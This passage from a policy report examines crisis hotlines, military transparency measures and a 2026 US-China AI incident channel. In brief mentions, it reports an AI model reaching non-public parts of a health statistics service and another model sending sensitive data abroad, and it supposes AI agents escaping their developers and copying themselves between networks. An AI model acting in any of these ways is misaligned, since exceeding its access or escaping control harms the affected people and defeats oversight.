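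Without that message, Soviet commanders might have taken the aircraft as a sign that the United States was entering the war. But conditions were favourable because Johnson knew the aircraft's orders, Soviet ships in the area could watch whether the aircraft followed them, and nobody had to respond within minutes. Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance into Syria. Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast, and the fighting ended that day.

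The hotline mattered less in the war of October 1973. Leonid Brezhnev used it on 23 October to complain that Israel was breaking a ceasefire, and Richard Nixon replied the same way. But Brezhnev sent his most serious message, warning that the Soviet Union might have to act alone in Egypt, through Ambassador Dobrynin the next evening. Washington put its forces on a higher alert worldwide around midnight, several hours before its written reply reached the Soviet embassy. Although the hotline was working, American officials chose to signal with the alert, which they wanted Moscow to notice and interpret for itself.

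### A duty to notify

The 1963 agreement created a line but did not oblige anyone to use it. The Accidents Measures Agreement, which the two governments signed in September 1971, said when they had to. Each promised to notify the other immediately of

- an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war;
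- unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems or their communications, if they created the same risk;
- planned missile launches that would go beyond its own territory in the direction of the other side.

The state that owned a weapon involved in an accident also had to try to make it harmless or destroy it. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, either side could ask the other for information. The two sides would mainly use the hotline for urgent messages.

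The second of these duties requires a state that detects something unusual to report it, even if that state did not cause it. This is useful when nobody yet knows who is responsible for an incident. If B's early-warning network stops working, B can report the interference without accusing A, and A then has an occasion to say whether it knows anything.

Each government failed to volunteer information about a false alarm that the other would have wanted to know about. In November 1979, a training program on an American warning computer made it look as if a Soviet attack was under way, and Brezhnev wrote to Jimmy Carter to complain about the resulting alert. The Soviet Union kept secret for years its own false alarm of 1983, which Stanislav Petrov had reported as a malfunction. It is debatable whether the agreement covered either case, since both alarms came from faulty equipment and there were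 no real objects to identify. Reporting such a fault means admitting that one's warning system is unreliable, and there is little to gain from reporting it once the alarm has passed.

### Unanswered calls between Washington and Beijing

A direct line had linked the American and Chinese presidents since 1998, but after the EP-3 collision of April 2001, the American ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, could not get Chinese officials to take his calls. This happened even though Prueher was a retired admiral who had commanded American forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers personally. A Chinese diplomat first met him about twelve hours after the collision, and American officials had to wait nearly three days to see the crew.

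The US and Chinese defence ministries added a hotline in 2008, but it did not ensure that they would talk in a crisis. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between the two defence ministers, and China refused. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's coordinator for Asia, had said in 2021 that such hotlines had rung for hours in empty rooms.

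Carla Freeman's explanation in AsiaOne fits the events of 2001 well: officials must wait for the leadership to settle on a position. An officer who apologised or blamed the American crew on the first day might have found on the third that the party leadership had taken a different position.

China's Defence Ministry gave a different reason in 2023. Its spokesman said the United States had failed to create a proper atmosphere for talks between the two militaries by shooting down the balloon. On this account, officials refused the call as a deliberate protest. Similarly, China had cancelled three sets of military talks in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. American officials and analysts also report that China makes a moral hazard argument against crisis channels, comparing them to seat belts for a speeding driver because they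 would make American forces more comfortable operating near China.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If Chinese officials lack authority, Beijing could give a duty officer advance permission to confirm receipt of a message and pass on basic facts. If they refuse to answer as a protest, better procedures won't help, and Washington should expect its calls to go unanswered when it most wants a reply. Each explanation is probably true of some incidents.

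The two governments also communicated more during the balloon incident than it seems. Their diplomats were talking, and on 3 February, the day before the shootdown, China's Foreign Ministry expressed regret and said that winds had blown a civilian weather airship off course. American officials rejected the claim about weather research, but some later told reporters that winds may have pushed the balloon away from a path towards Guam. China's explanation may therefore have been true about the accident but false about the mission. A navy whose surveillance drone strays over a border will be tempted to give a similar explanation, and lying about the drone's mission will make it harder to convince the other side that the crossing was an accident.

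### An accidental missile

On the evening of 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched an unarmed BrahMos supersonic cruise missile. No AI was involved, but the launch is the closest precedent for an AI accident. According to the Pakistani military, the missile first flew towards an Indian test range, then turned, crossed the border and came down near the town of Mian Channu, 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. The flight lasted just under seven minutes. The missile damaged property but killed nobody.

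India and Pakistan had several ways to discuss the launch. Their directors general of military operations have a hotline, which officers on both sides normally use every week, and their foreign secretaries have another. The two countries had also agreed in 2005 to announce ballistic missile tests and in 2007 to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, but neither agreement covered the accidental launch of an unarmed cruise missile.

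India did not use the military hotline to explain. Pakistan's military announced the incident at a press conference on 10 March, and India admitted it only on 11 March, two days after the launch. In a public statement, India blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, called the incident deeply regrettable and promised an inquiry. Pakistan's national security adviser complained that India had not told Pakistan immediately. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation, but India did not accept.

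The first explanation was also incomplete. In August 2022 India's air force dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedures. The air force later told a Delhi court that the crew had left the missiles' combat connectors attached. If India had made a statement on the first evening, its account of the cause would have been even less accurate, but India could still have told Pakistan that nobody had ordered the launch and no more missiles were coming.

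Pakistan therefore showed restraint without receiving a prompt excuse. In the Bayesian account of such messages, silence from the other side should have made Pakistan more suspicious, but it had other evidence. Its radar had tracked a single missile that changed direction in flight and hit nothing of military value, and no second missile followed. The border was also unusually quiet because the two armies had renewed a ceasefire in February 2021. Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile back but held off because its first assessment suggested that something was wrong.

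The same missile might have led to a different decision if it had arrived during a crisis and had carried a warhead or come down on a crowded town. Such a crisis came on 7 May 2025, when India struck targets in Pakistan after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India's director general of military operations said he had tried to explain the strikes to his Pakistani counterpart, who turned him away and said a severe response was coming. Four days of air, missile and drone attacks followed.

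On 10 May the hotline worked. By India's account, Pakistan's embassy asked at 12:37 for a call. The Pakistani side had technical trouble with the line, and the two officers spoke at 15:35. They agreed to stop firing at 17:00. There were violations that night, but the ceasefire held, and the officers spoke again on 12 May about keeping it. The hotline's role in ending the fighting is disputed. Donald Trump says American mediation ended it, which India denies. Either way, someone had to set a time for both armies to stop, and these officers could do so because both governments had by then decided to stop fighting.

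### The 2026 agreement

Washington and Beijing announced their AI channel at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026. According to the American text, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and agreed to establish a communication channel for "SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.

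The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has nearly the same content but keeps the term AI and puts the next exchange "in November". It lists both items between cooperation against drug trafficking and the lease of two pandas to Zoo Atlanta. Neither text specifies who will run the channel, what counts as an incident or whether incidents must be reported. The agreement resembles the 1963 agreement in this respect and lacks most of what the superpowers added in 1971.

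#### What counts as an incident

American officials have hinted at what the channel might cover. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) described the original proposal as a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had discussed it with Vice Premier He Lifeng. According to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026), their talks covered AI agents that nobody controls and the use of AI by non-state groups for cyber or biological attacks, neither of which is a clash between armed forces.

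These categories still leave hard cases. In an interview on *The Axios Show*, reported by Brown, Bessent described an incident in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic. That might be a matter for the two governments or for the two companies. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) describes another case, in which an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Beijing would surely have wanted an alert, but Washington could have sent one only after OpenAI had noticed the problem and reported it.

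#### Who would answer

China's Commerce Ministry said that the first exchange took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The most visible officials so far are therefore a treasury secretary and a vice premier who negotiate about tariffs. An advantage of this arrangement is that the trade teams talk often, while China has tended to cut off military channels in protest. But a trade negotiator is unlikely to know why a naval drone has turned towards a frigate, and has no authority over the fleet.

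Apart from the AI channel, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's text. *The US and China Are Preparing a Memorandum to Prevent Military Incidents* (Tserkovny, 2026) relays, in Russian, a South China Morning Post story that in mid-November disagreements inside the American administration were slowing the work. If the memorandum doesn't cover AI and the AI channel excludes military operations, an accident with an autonomous warship could fall outside both.

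#### What has happened since

Progress has been hard to see. Brown reports that a week after the channel was announced at the summit, Bessent said in the Axios interview that he still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would accept it. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in a speech on 10 November he still described the alert channel as a future step, along with an exchange of testing methods. On 17 November, EconoTimes found no public information about who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or how the other side should respond, and no announced date for the November exchange.

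Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). He had expected American and Chinese officials to work on the AI dialogue during the visit, but public reports do not make clear whether the promised exchange was held as a separate meeting or the leaders' conversation took its place. There is also no public sign that the alert channel is operating.

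None of this proves failure. The 1963 hotline took ten weeks to go from signature to first message, but its engineers knew exactly what to build. The US and China have agreed to have an AI channel before agreeing on its purpose. The day after the announcement, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel. Two months later, that was still the main gap.

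#### A staffed centre as a model

*Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) discusses the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers as a model. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create them in 1987, and the American and Russian centres still keep a line open at all hours. Duty officers, not leaders, use the line to exchange messages in agreed formats. Most of the messages are routine, such as notice of a missile launch.

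A standard form may suit Beijing better than a telephone. An official might be able to fill in "we have received your message of 14:25" before the leadership has met, because it commits the government to nothing. The two sides would also have to decide in advance what counts as an incident in order to write the form's fields.

The one precedent for using such a centre for software dates from 2013, when Washington and Moscow agreed to exchange messages about serious cyber incidents through theirs. The Obama administration reportedly first used this arrangement in October 2016, to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. Russia's reply was noncommittal. The warning got through quickly and reliably, but Russia was acting on purpose, and a channel for explaining accidents is little help in that case.

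### Minutes against seconds

An obvious objection to hotlines is that they are too slow. Suppose that two network-defence programs provoke each other, as in Tianjiao Jiang's scenario, and that each side responds every two seconds. If an officer needs ten minutes to learn of the problem, reach a counterpart and explain it, the programs will have gone through 300 rounds by then. Weapons that have to travel are slower, but they often still leave too little time for a call. The BrahMos was in the air for less than seven minutes, and B's frigate captain has four minutes. By comparison, Kosygin needed an hour to answer a friendly message in 1967, and in 2025 India and Pakistan took three hours to connect a call that both of them wanted.

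So a hotline cannot protect the frigate, and only limits that engineers built into the machines beforehand will help in the first few minutes. A could try to speed up the alert by letting software send it before an officer understands what has gone wrong. B would then have to decide whether to trust a message that no human in A had approved, about a system that had just malfunctioned. If false alerts were frequent, B's officers would soon start to ignore the alerts.

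But an incident that starts in seconds can take days to become a war, because people usually decide on the next step. After the collision, B's government has to choose whether to sink A's other vessels, and a call in the first hour could reach it before it decides. Similarly, the 1967 message about the *Liberty* came some three hours after the attack, but early enough to explain what American aircraft would do next.

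A more serious difficulty is that A's duty officer may not know why the vessel turned. Logs take time to read, and with a machine-learning system the engineers may not find a clear cause. India's experience suggests that a government should be wary of naming a cause early. A could still truthfully report at 14:25 that one of its vessels turned towards B's frigate at 14:10, that no officer ordered the turn, and that the cause is unknown. It could add that it is recalling the five other vessels of the same type and will not respond if B disables the one that turned, and it could promise another message at 15:00.

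Much of that message is about the future, so B can check it. If the five vessels head for port, the recall supports A's account. If they stay, B knows within the hour that the message was worthless. B can't check the statement that nobody ordered the turn, and should give it little weight by itself. A also has to know which of its vessels run the same software and have an officer on duty with the authority to recall them, which most navies would need to arrange before the incident.

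A hotline is best suited to slower accidents. An AI agent that escapes its developer's control and copies itself between networks may spread over hours or days. A warning with the agent's known addresses and methods would let the other country block it, even if the developer cannot yet explain how it escaped. A warning would also help against a terrorist group with a stolen model. In both cases the two governments want nearly the same thing, so the receiver has good reason to believe the sender. Bessent and He reportedly discussed these risks, so the channel may be better designed for them than for the military encounters that most proposals for military AI address. However, sending a warning reveals a weakness in the sender's own laboratories, and the events of 1979 and 1983 give reason to doubt that governments will do so promptly.

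Either side can also use the channel to ask questions. If B finds a strange program in a military network, it can ask whether A knows anything about it before treating it as an attack. A may lie or say nothing, but an early question gives A a chance to withdraw a program that has gone further than anyone intended, without having to answer a public accusation.

All of these uses depend on someone answering. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before they need the channel. Their leaders have been meeting often, with three meetings in 2026 by the end of November and a fourth planned in Miami, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). But these meetings do not give a duty officer permission to answer a message at night. The American and Soviet hotline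 operators of 1963 sent each other test messages every hour. A weekly test of the new channel would be enough to find out whether anyone in Beijing or Washington has permission to answer.

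## Historical record: data exchange and notice of exercises

Governments use hotlines after something has gone wrong. In Europe they also tried to prevent alarm by telling each other about their forces and exercises in advance. According to a history published by the OSCE, states wanted early warning of a surprise attack. An army can gather troops for an attack under cover of an exercise, and both Cold War alliances regularly held very large exercises.

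### From Helsinki to Vienna

In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states promised 21 days' notice of manoeuvres by more than 25,000 troops. Each notice included the exercise's purpose, participating forces, area and dates. States could invite observers but did not have to. The Soviet Union had to report only exercises within 250 kilometres of its European borders, and no other state had the right to check its reports.

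In September 1981 the Soviet Union held an exercise called Zapad ("West") near Poland, where the Solidarity movement was opening its first congress. Moscow gave notice but left out the exercise's name and the number of troops. That number, which turned out to be about 100,000, would have worried the neighbours most. The United States called the omissions a violation.

Talks on stronger measures opened in Stockholm in January 1984. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*, a substantial result looked possible only in late summer 1986, when Moscow showed that it would accept on-site inspection. The agreement lowered the threshold for giving notice to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks and doubled the notice period to 42 days. It also required states to publish a calendar of exercises each November. It banned exercises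 with more than 40,000 troops unless they were in the calendar, and those with more than 75,000 unless states had announced them two years ahead.

A state that doubted another's compliance could now demand an inspection, and the other could not refuse unless it had already accepted three that year. The inspected state had to admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours, and they then had 48 hours to inspect from the ground or the air. American officers carried out the first inspection near Minsk in August 1987.

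Any calming effect after 1986 may therefore have come from the inspectors or Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms rather than the notices. Only the eleven years before Stockholm show how disclosure worked on its own, and the 1981 exercise is a discouraging example.

These inspectors could count tanks and watch where the tanks went, but they had no right to look inside vehicles, aircraft or ships. An inspection on the same terms today would give no access to the software in an AI-equipped vehicle, so a state that refuses to show its code could in principle still accept the inspection.

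The first Vienna Document, the CSCE's *Document of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1990), added a yearly data exchange. By 15 December, each state had to report where its units were based, how many people and major weapons they had, and what new weapons it planned to deploy the next year. It also had to report its military budget, and other states had two months to ask questions about it. A state worried by unusual troop movements could demand an explanation, which was due within 48 hours. States could check the data by visiting one another's military units.

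The table shows how the terms for ordinary land exercises changed. The later figures come from the 1992 and 1999 texts in CVCE, a Luxembourg archive of European history, and from a summary of the 2011 version by the Bulgarian Ministry of Defence (2018).

| Agreement | Notice required for | Notice period | Observers required at | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, 1975 | More than 25,000 troops | 21 days | No level; invitations were voluntary | Notice of exercises |
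| Stockholm, 1986 | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 days | 17,000 troops | Compulsory inspection and yearly calendars |
| Vienna, 1990 | As in 1986 | 42 days | As in 1986 | Yearly data on forces, weapons plans and budgets |
| Vienna, 1992 | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | 42 days | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Lower thresholds |
| Vienna, 1999 and 2011 | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured vehicles or 250 artillery pieces | 42 days | 13,000 troops, or similar counts of weapons | Counts of other weapons; regional measures |

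### Staying below the threshold

European armies shrank after the Cold War, and most exercises no longer reached 9,000 troops. *From crisis to strategy* (Graef 2025) finds that the great majority of notices since 2005 have been either voluntary or made under a 2012 rule that requires a state with no exercise large enough to report to announce one smaller exercise a year. Small forces could still start a war. According to the OSCE's history, the deployments before the Russian-Georgian war of August 2008 were too small to require observers.

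States could make large exercises look smaller by dividing them. *How Russia's retreat from the Vienna Document information exchange undermines European security* (Rosa-Hernández, 2023) describes NATO members' complaints that Russia split big exercises into parts, each with fewer than 13,000 troops. The rules made this easier because they counted only troops in a single activity under a single command. Russia called some of the parts "snap" exercises, meaning surprise tests of readiness. Since 1986, states have been allowed to wait until the troops start moving to announce such exercises, and they need not invite observers unless the exercise lasts more than 72 hours. Russia argued correctly that earlier notice would defeat the purpose of a surprise test, but such a test is also good cover for an attack.

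Like Russia, NATO states benefited from these rules. Graef notes that many NATO exercises cross several borders, but the Vienna Document is written for exercises in a single country, so the part in each country often falls below the threshold.

Inspections did not close the gap. Each state had to accept three a year, and the OSCE history describes a rush to use them up at the start of each year. After that, nobody could demand another inspection of that state until the following January.

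#### The Zapad exercises

For Zapad-2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops, 300 short of the number that would have required observers. Western governments thought the real total was several times higher.

Belarus first announced more than 13,000 troops for Zapad-2025, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia and Belarus Decrease Parameters of Zapad-2025 Joint Military Exercise*. It later cut the number by about half, which may have put the exercise below the Vienna Document's thresholds for both notice and observation, but it promised notice and observers anyway. Its defence minister told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that Belarus had invited every state participating in the Vienna Document. American officers attended as observers.

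Vladimir Putin visited the Belarus-Russia exercise and said 100,000 troops were taking part. AFP's *Putin says 100,000 troops take part in Belarus-Russia drills* (2025) compares this with the 7,000 Belarus had given for the part on its own territory. Lithuania's State Security Department estimated the total at no more than 30,000 and thought Putin had exaggerated to deter Russia's enemies.

The figures of 7,000 and 30,000 may both be right, since the exercise used 41 training grounds on land and at sea in two countries. A notice about Belarus could be accurate and still leave out most of the exercise. Putin's figure suggests another difficulty, since a government may want to look harmless in a notice but powerful on television. Lithuania could still reject his claim without access to Russian records, because another 70,000 soldiers would have been hard to miss.

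### Russia stops reporting

In spring 2021, as Russian forces gathered near Ukraine, Kyiv used the Vienna Document to demand an explanation. Russia said it had no obligation to give one, although it let Swiss inspectors visit two regions near the border. In January 2022 Latvia asked to inspect Russian activities around a joint exercise with Belarus. Russia refused, citing Covid-19, and then suspended all such visits. In February troops who had arrived in Belarus for the exercise invaded Ukraine.

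Rosa-Hernández judges that the Vienna Document did little to prevent Russia's invasion of Ukraine but made it easier for Ukraine and NATO countries to call attention to the build-up. Satellite photographs had already shown the troops. Russia's refusal to receive a few inspectors added evidence about the troops' purpose, because Russia cited the pandemic as its reason while moving tens of thousands of soldiers.

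Russia stopped its yearly reports soon afterwards, announcing the decision in a letter of 16 January 2023 (European Pravda, *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE*, 2023). In the letter, Russia blamed the Czech Republic, which had stopped applying the Vienna Document towards Russia, and Ukraine, which had said it would not take part in that year's exchange. Russia also said that any data it provided would certainly reach both countries (Rosa Hernández, *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange*, 2023). The defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, had argued in August 2022 that without trust "the verification mechanism actually becomes a source of intelligence information". This is a reasonable worry for a country at war, even one that started the war, and it is the security objection that Coe and Vaynman describe in their theory of arms control.

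The data exchange between Russia and the West was never properly tested without inspection. Russia did not deliver the first report due after the visits ended, but war had broken out in the meantime, so nobody can say whether the exchange would have continued without inspection in peacetime.

Other states kept exchanging data. By February 2023, 54 of the 57 states had sent theirs, four of them late, and two of the remaining three had not reported for years. Graef says that Ukraine has since stopped too. The German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025) reports that many states still carry out inspections and other measures, but that Russia has blocked every update since 2016. Most of the remaining exchange is therefore between states with little reason to fear each other.

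The Vienna Document also asks states to explain dangerous military incidents, and Miotto would extend this provision to AI-equipped drones. In September 2022 a Russian fighter fired two missiles near a British surveillance aircraft over the Black Sea. Russia blamed a malfunction, and the British government publicly accepted this. Graef cites intercepted communications suggesting that the pilot fired deliberately after an ambiguous order from the ground. If so, Russia's account of the missile was false, but it may still have correctly conveyed that Moscow had not decided to attack, which mattered more to London. An AI malfunction would be an even more convenient explanation, because outsiders would find it harder to disprove.

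### Biological weapons: declarations without inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention is a better test of disclosure alone. It took effect in 1975 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year, and in 1991 they expanded the list of subjects. Each state is supposed to report by 15 April on its high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, relevant laws and vaccine factories. It must also say whether it has had an offensive or defensive programme since 1946.

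Participation has grown slowly. Fewer than 20 states reported in 1987, the first year, and about 70 a year did so in the early 2010s. By the mid-2020s, a little over 100 of the nearly 190 members were reporting. Some of those reports are not public.

When almost half the members send nothing, the others learn very little from a missing report. Most of the states that don't report probably have no biological programme and no official with time to fill in the forms. Russia's missing report in 2023 was far more noticeable because nearly every other Vienna Document state had reported.

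#### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and was one of its three depositary states. At about the same time, it built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and were still doing so in 1988.

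From 1987 the Soviet Union also submitted yearly reports, which listed laboratories but presented their work as defensive or civilian and left out the offensive programme. Western governments learned the programme's true scale mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director who defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They saw equipment that made little sense for vaccine research, including chambers for testing explosions, but their hosts still denied any offensive work.

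In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. In its report that year, Russia acknowledged an offensive programme lasting from 1946 until March 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect. The report contained little about the capacity to mass-produce weapons, which former insiders later described in detail. Visits under a separate agreement with the United States and Britain soon broke down, and no Western inspector ever entered the main military laboratories. The State Department now assesses that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

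A state can also omit activities from its reports without running an offensive programme. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and a small germ factory to learn what an enemy could do. The United States considered the work defensive but had not included it in its reports. A rival that discovered the omission would have had good reason to doubt the rest of those reports. In July 2001 Washington had rejected a draft agreement to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that they would expose defence and commercial secrets without catching cheats.

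This record counts against relying on declarations alone. The reports did not expose the largest violation, and there is little sign that writing them restrained anyone in Moscow. They may have helped elsewhere by making governments find out what their own laboratories were doing. A false report also leaves a written record, but others can use it only after a defector or a leak contradicts it.

Military AI resembles biology in that the same equipment has civilian and military uses, a dangerous project may fit inside an ordinary building, and the difference between defence and offence can be mostly a matter of intent. Unlike a biological weapon, which is useless to a state until the state attacks, military AI navigates ships and aircraft every day, where others can watch it.

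### Missile launches

A much narrower agreement, made by the United States and the Soviet Union in May 1988, has done better. It requires each side to give the other at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range ballistic missile from land or from a submarine. The notice, sent through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, includes the planned date, launch area and impact area, but not the missile's design or whether the test succeeded.

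The recipient of a launch notice can check nearly all of it. Early-warning satellites detect the heat of a launch within a minute or so, and radars track the missile's path. If a missile is launched without notice, or heads in a different direction from the one announced, the other side knows almost at once.

Within a few weeks in early 2023, Russia refused to provide its Vienna Document data and suspended New START, but said it would keep sending missile launch notices under the 1988 agreement. China has no such agreement with the United States, but gave it some warning before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. The Pentagon welcomed the warning as a way to avoid misunderstanding.

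Notice of missile tests has worked better than notice of exercises, more because of states' incentives than because launches are easy to see. Hiding a big exercise may bring a military advantage, while a test missile that looks like an attack mainly endangers the state that fires it. Satellites can see tanks too, and Russia still kept its exercises below the notification thresholds.

A notice must also reach the crews who will detect the activity. In January 1995 Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. It had told Russia in advance, but the message never got to the radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile fired from a submarine. The alarm reached Yeltsin, who activated his nuclear briefcase before the rocket fell into the sea. Similarly, a notice about uncrewed vessels would not help B's frigate if the foreign ministry did not pass it on.

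Nobody can show how many false alarms the 1988 agreement has prevented, because prevented alarms leave no record. But the agreement costs very little, and both sides still want it.

### Cyber measures

Cyber operations are at the other extreme because they usually depend on secrecy. Under the sixteen voluntary OSCE measures of 2013 and 2016, states share their views on cyber threats, describe their strategies and institutions, name contact officials, and offer to consult when an incident might cause tension. They do not report what their military hackers can do or which networks they have entered.

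States have mostly used the parts of these arrangements that reveal least. Nearly all OSCE members have named contacts, and the organisation tests whether they answer. The UN opened a similar worldwide directory in May 2024, and more than 100 states had joined by the following year. There is little public evidence that anyone has used these arrangements to establish the facts of a serious attack. Governments may have done so privately, but the known cases are not encouraging.

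In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, including the Danish shipping firm Maersk, and caused roughly ten billion dollars in damage. The United States and Britain later attributed the attack to Russian military intelligence, which Russia denied. Russia, Ukraine, Denmark and the United States had all accepted the OSCE measures. The program probably spread much further than its makers intended. A warning could have limited such an accident, but to give one, Russia would have had to admit that it had attacked Ukraine.

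The same problem would arise if an AI agent escaped during a secret operation. A state can accept the embarrassment of reporting an accident in its own laboratory, but reporting one in a rival's network would mean admitting that it had broken in. The measures are therefore more useful against criminals, or for asking who runs a suspicious server, than for controlling what governments do to each other.

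### What a rival could check about military AI

The next table applies this record to information states might exchange about AI. In the table, B has satellites, radar, spies and people who read A's newspapers, but no access to A's systems.

| Item | What B could compare it with | What would stay hidden | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | Published orders, training manuals and how A's forces behave | Whether officers follow the policy, and any secret exceptions | OSCE cyber exchanges |
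| Budgets | Contracts, company accounts and new buildings | AI spending inside other projects | Vienna budget reports |
| Exercise dates | Ships, aircraft and radio traffic in the announced area | Which decisions the software made | Vienna notices |
| Testing procedures | Visible trials, job advertisements and technical papers | Tests in simulation, all results, and whether anyone acted on a failure | Biological weapons reports |
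| Model capabilities | Performance in public view and captured equipment | Performance in other conditions, and anything changed since | Biological weapons reports |

Exercise dates are the easiest to check, while budget figures can mislead even when states report them honestly. If a state buys a radar for $50 million and a fifth of the price is for software that recognises targets, it could report $10 million, $50 million or nothing as spending on military AI. States would need common rules for such cases before they could compare one country's spending from year to year, let alone compare countries. Even then, spending would be a poor guide to capability, because a state may adapt a commercial model that someone else paid to train.

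Other states cannot easily check whether a state is following a policy unless the policy governs visible conduct. For instance, if a state broke a promise to let a lawyer review every targeting system, the others might never find out.

The biological record is the most worrying precedent for exchanging data on testing procedures and model capabilities. B might photograph target barges at a test range, but most trials of navigation software could take place on a computer. B can learn a good deal about a drone's hardware, and perhaps its program, by capturing one, but only about the version it captured. States might still exchange information about testing and capabilities to help their engineers, but B should not change its military plans because of it.

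Even an accurate yearly report can go out of date quickly when it covers software. A tank reported on 15 December will probably be much the same in June, but A could replace the software in its whole fleet in February, ten months before the next report. A short notice before each change in the vessels' visible behaviour would be more useful than a long yearly report, and B could check the notice the next time the vessels appeared.

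#### Where to set a threshold

The European system depended on counting. Officials could dispute whether an exercise involved 12,700 soldiers or 40,000, but they agreed on what a soldier was. Software has no obvious equivalent unit. Ten thousand copies of one program may do less harm than a single copy of another, and making another copy is nearly free. The computing power used to train a model can be measured, but a threshold based on it could miss small models with military uses, such as steering a patrol boat.

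Negotiators could instead set the threshold for notice by the number of machines. They might require notice whenever 20 or more uncrewed vessels operate together, with a lower threshold near disputed waters. The count should include remotely piloted vessels because the rule, like a closed area, is easier to police if it covers all uncrewed craft.

Russia's exercises suggest how states would evade such a rule. A could send out two groups of 19 vessels under different commanders, or call the exercise a surprise test. The rule would have to count together all vessels operating in the same area in the same week, whoever commanded them, and require notice of surprise tests when they begin. It would still not cover a single vessel with a dangerous fault, such as the one that turned towards B's frigate.

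European governments may disagree over where to discuss military AI before they can argue over numbers. Graef reports that Spain proposed a discussion of the responsible military use of new technologies at the OSCE's security forum in January 2025. Russia opposed it, saying that the subject belonged in the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

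## Official declarations: human control of nuclear and other military decisions

Governments' declarations to each other about AI and nuclear weapons have so far been much shorter than a data exchange about their forces, usually a single sentence promising that humans will stay in control. The wording has changed several times since 2022, and each version covers different parts of the process that leads to a nuclear launch.

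### The declarations in order

The United States, Britain and France made the first joint commitment in July 2022, in a working paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised to "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The SIPRI paper *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) points out that the three states also promised, in the same document, to give leaders enough time in a crisis to gather information and consider what to do. That promise doesn't mention AI, but a state that kept it could not use AI simply to speed up the whole process.

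The United States then tried to get other countries to make the same commitment. In February 2023 it put the same words into a draft of its Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI. It dropped the nuclear clause before the formal launch that November, because consultations with allies had suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion". The wording reappeared in September 2024 in the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding text from a summit on military AI in Seoul. More than 60 countries endorsed it, including four with nuclear weapons: the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan. China attended the summit but did not endorse the text.

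Two months later, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the phrase, which gave China a stated position on the subject. The phrase is narrower than the 2022 promise because it leaves out actions that inform or carry out the decision.

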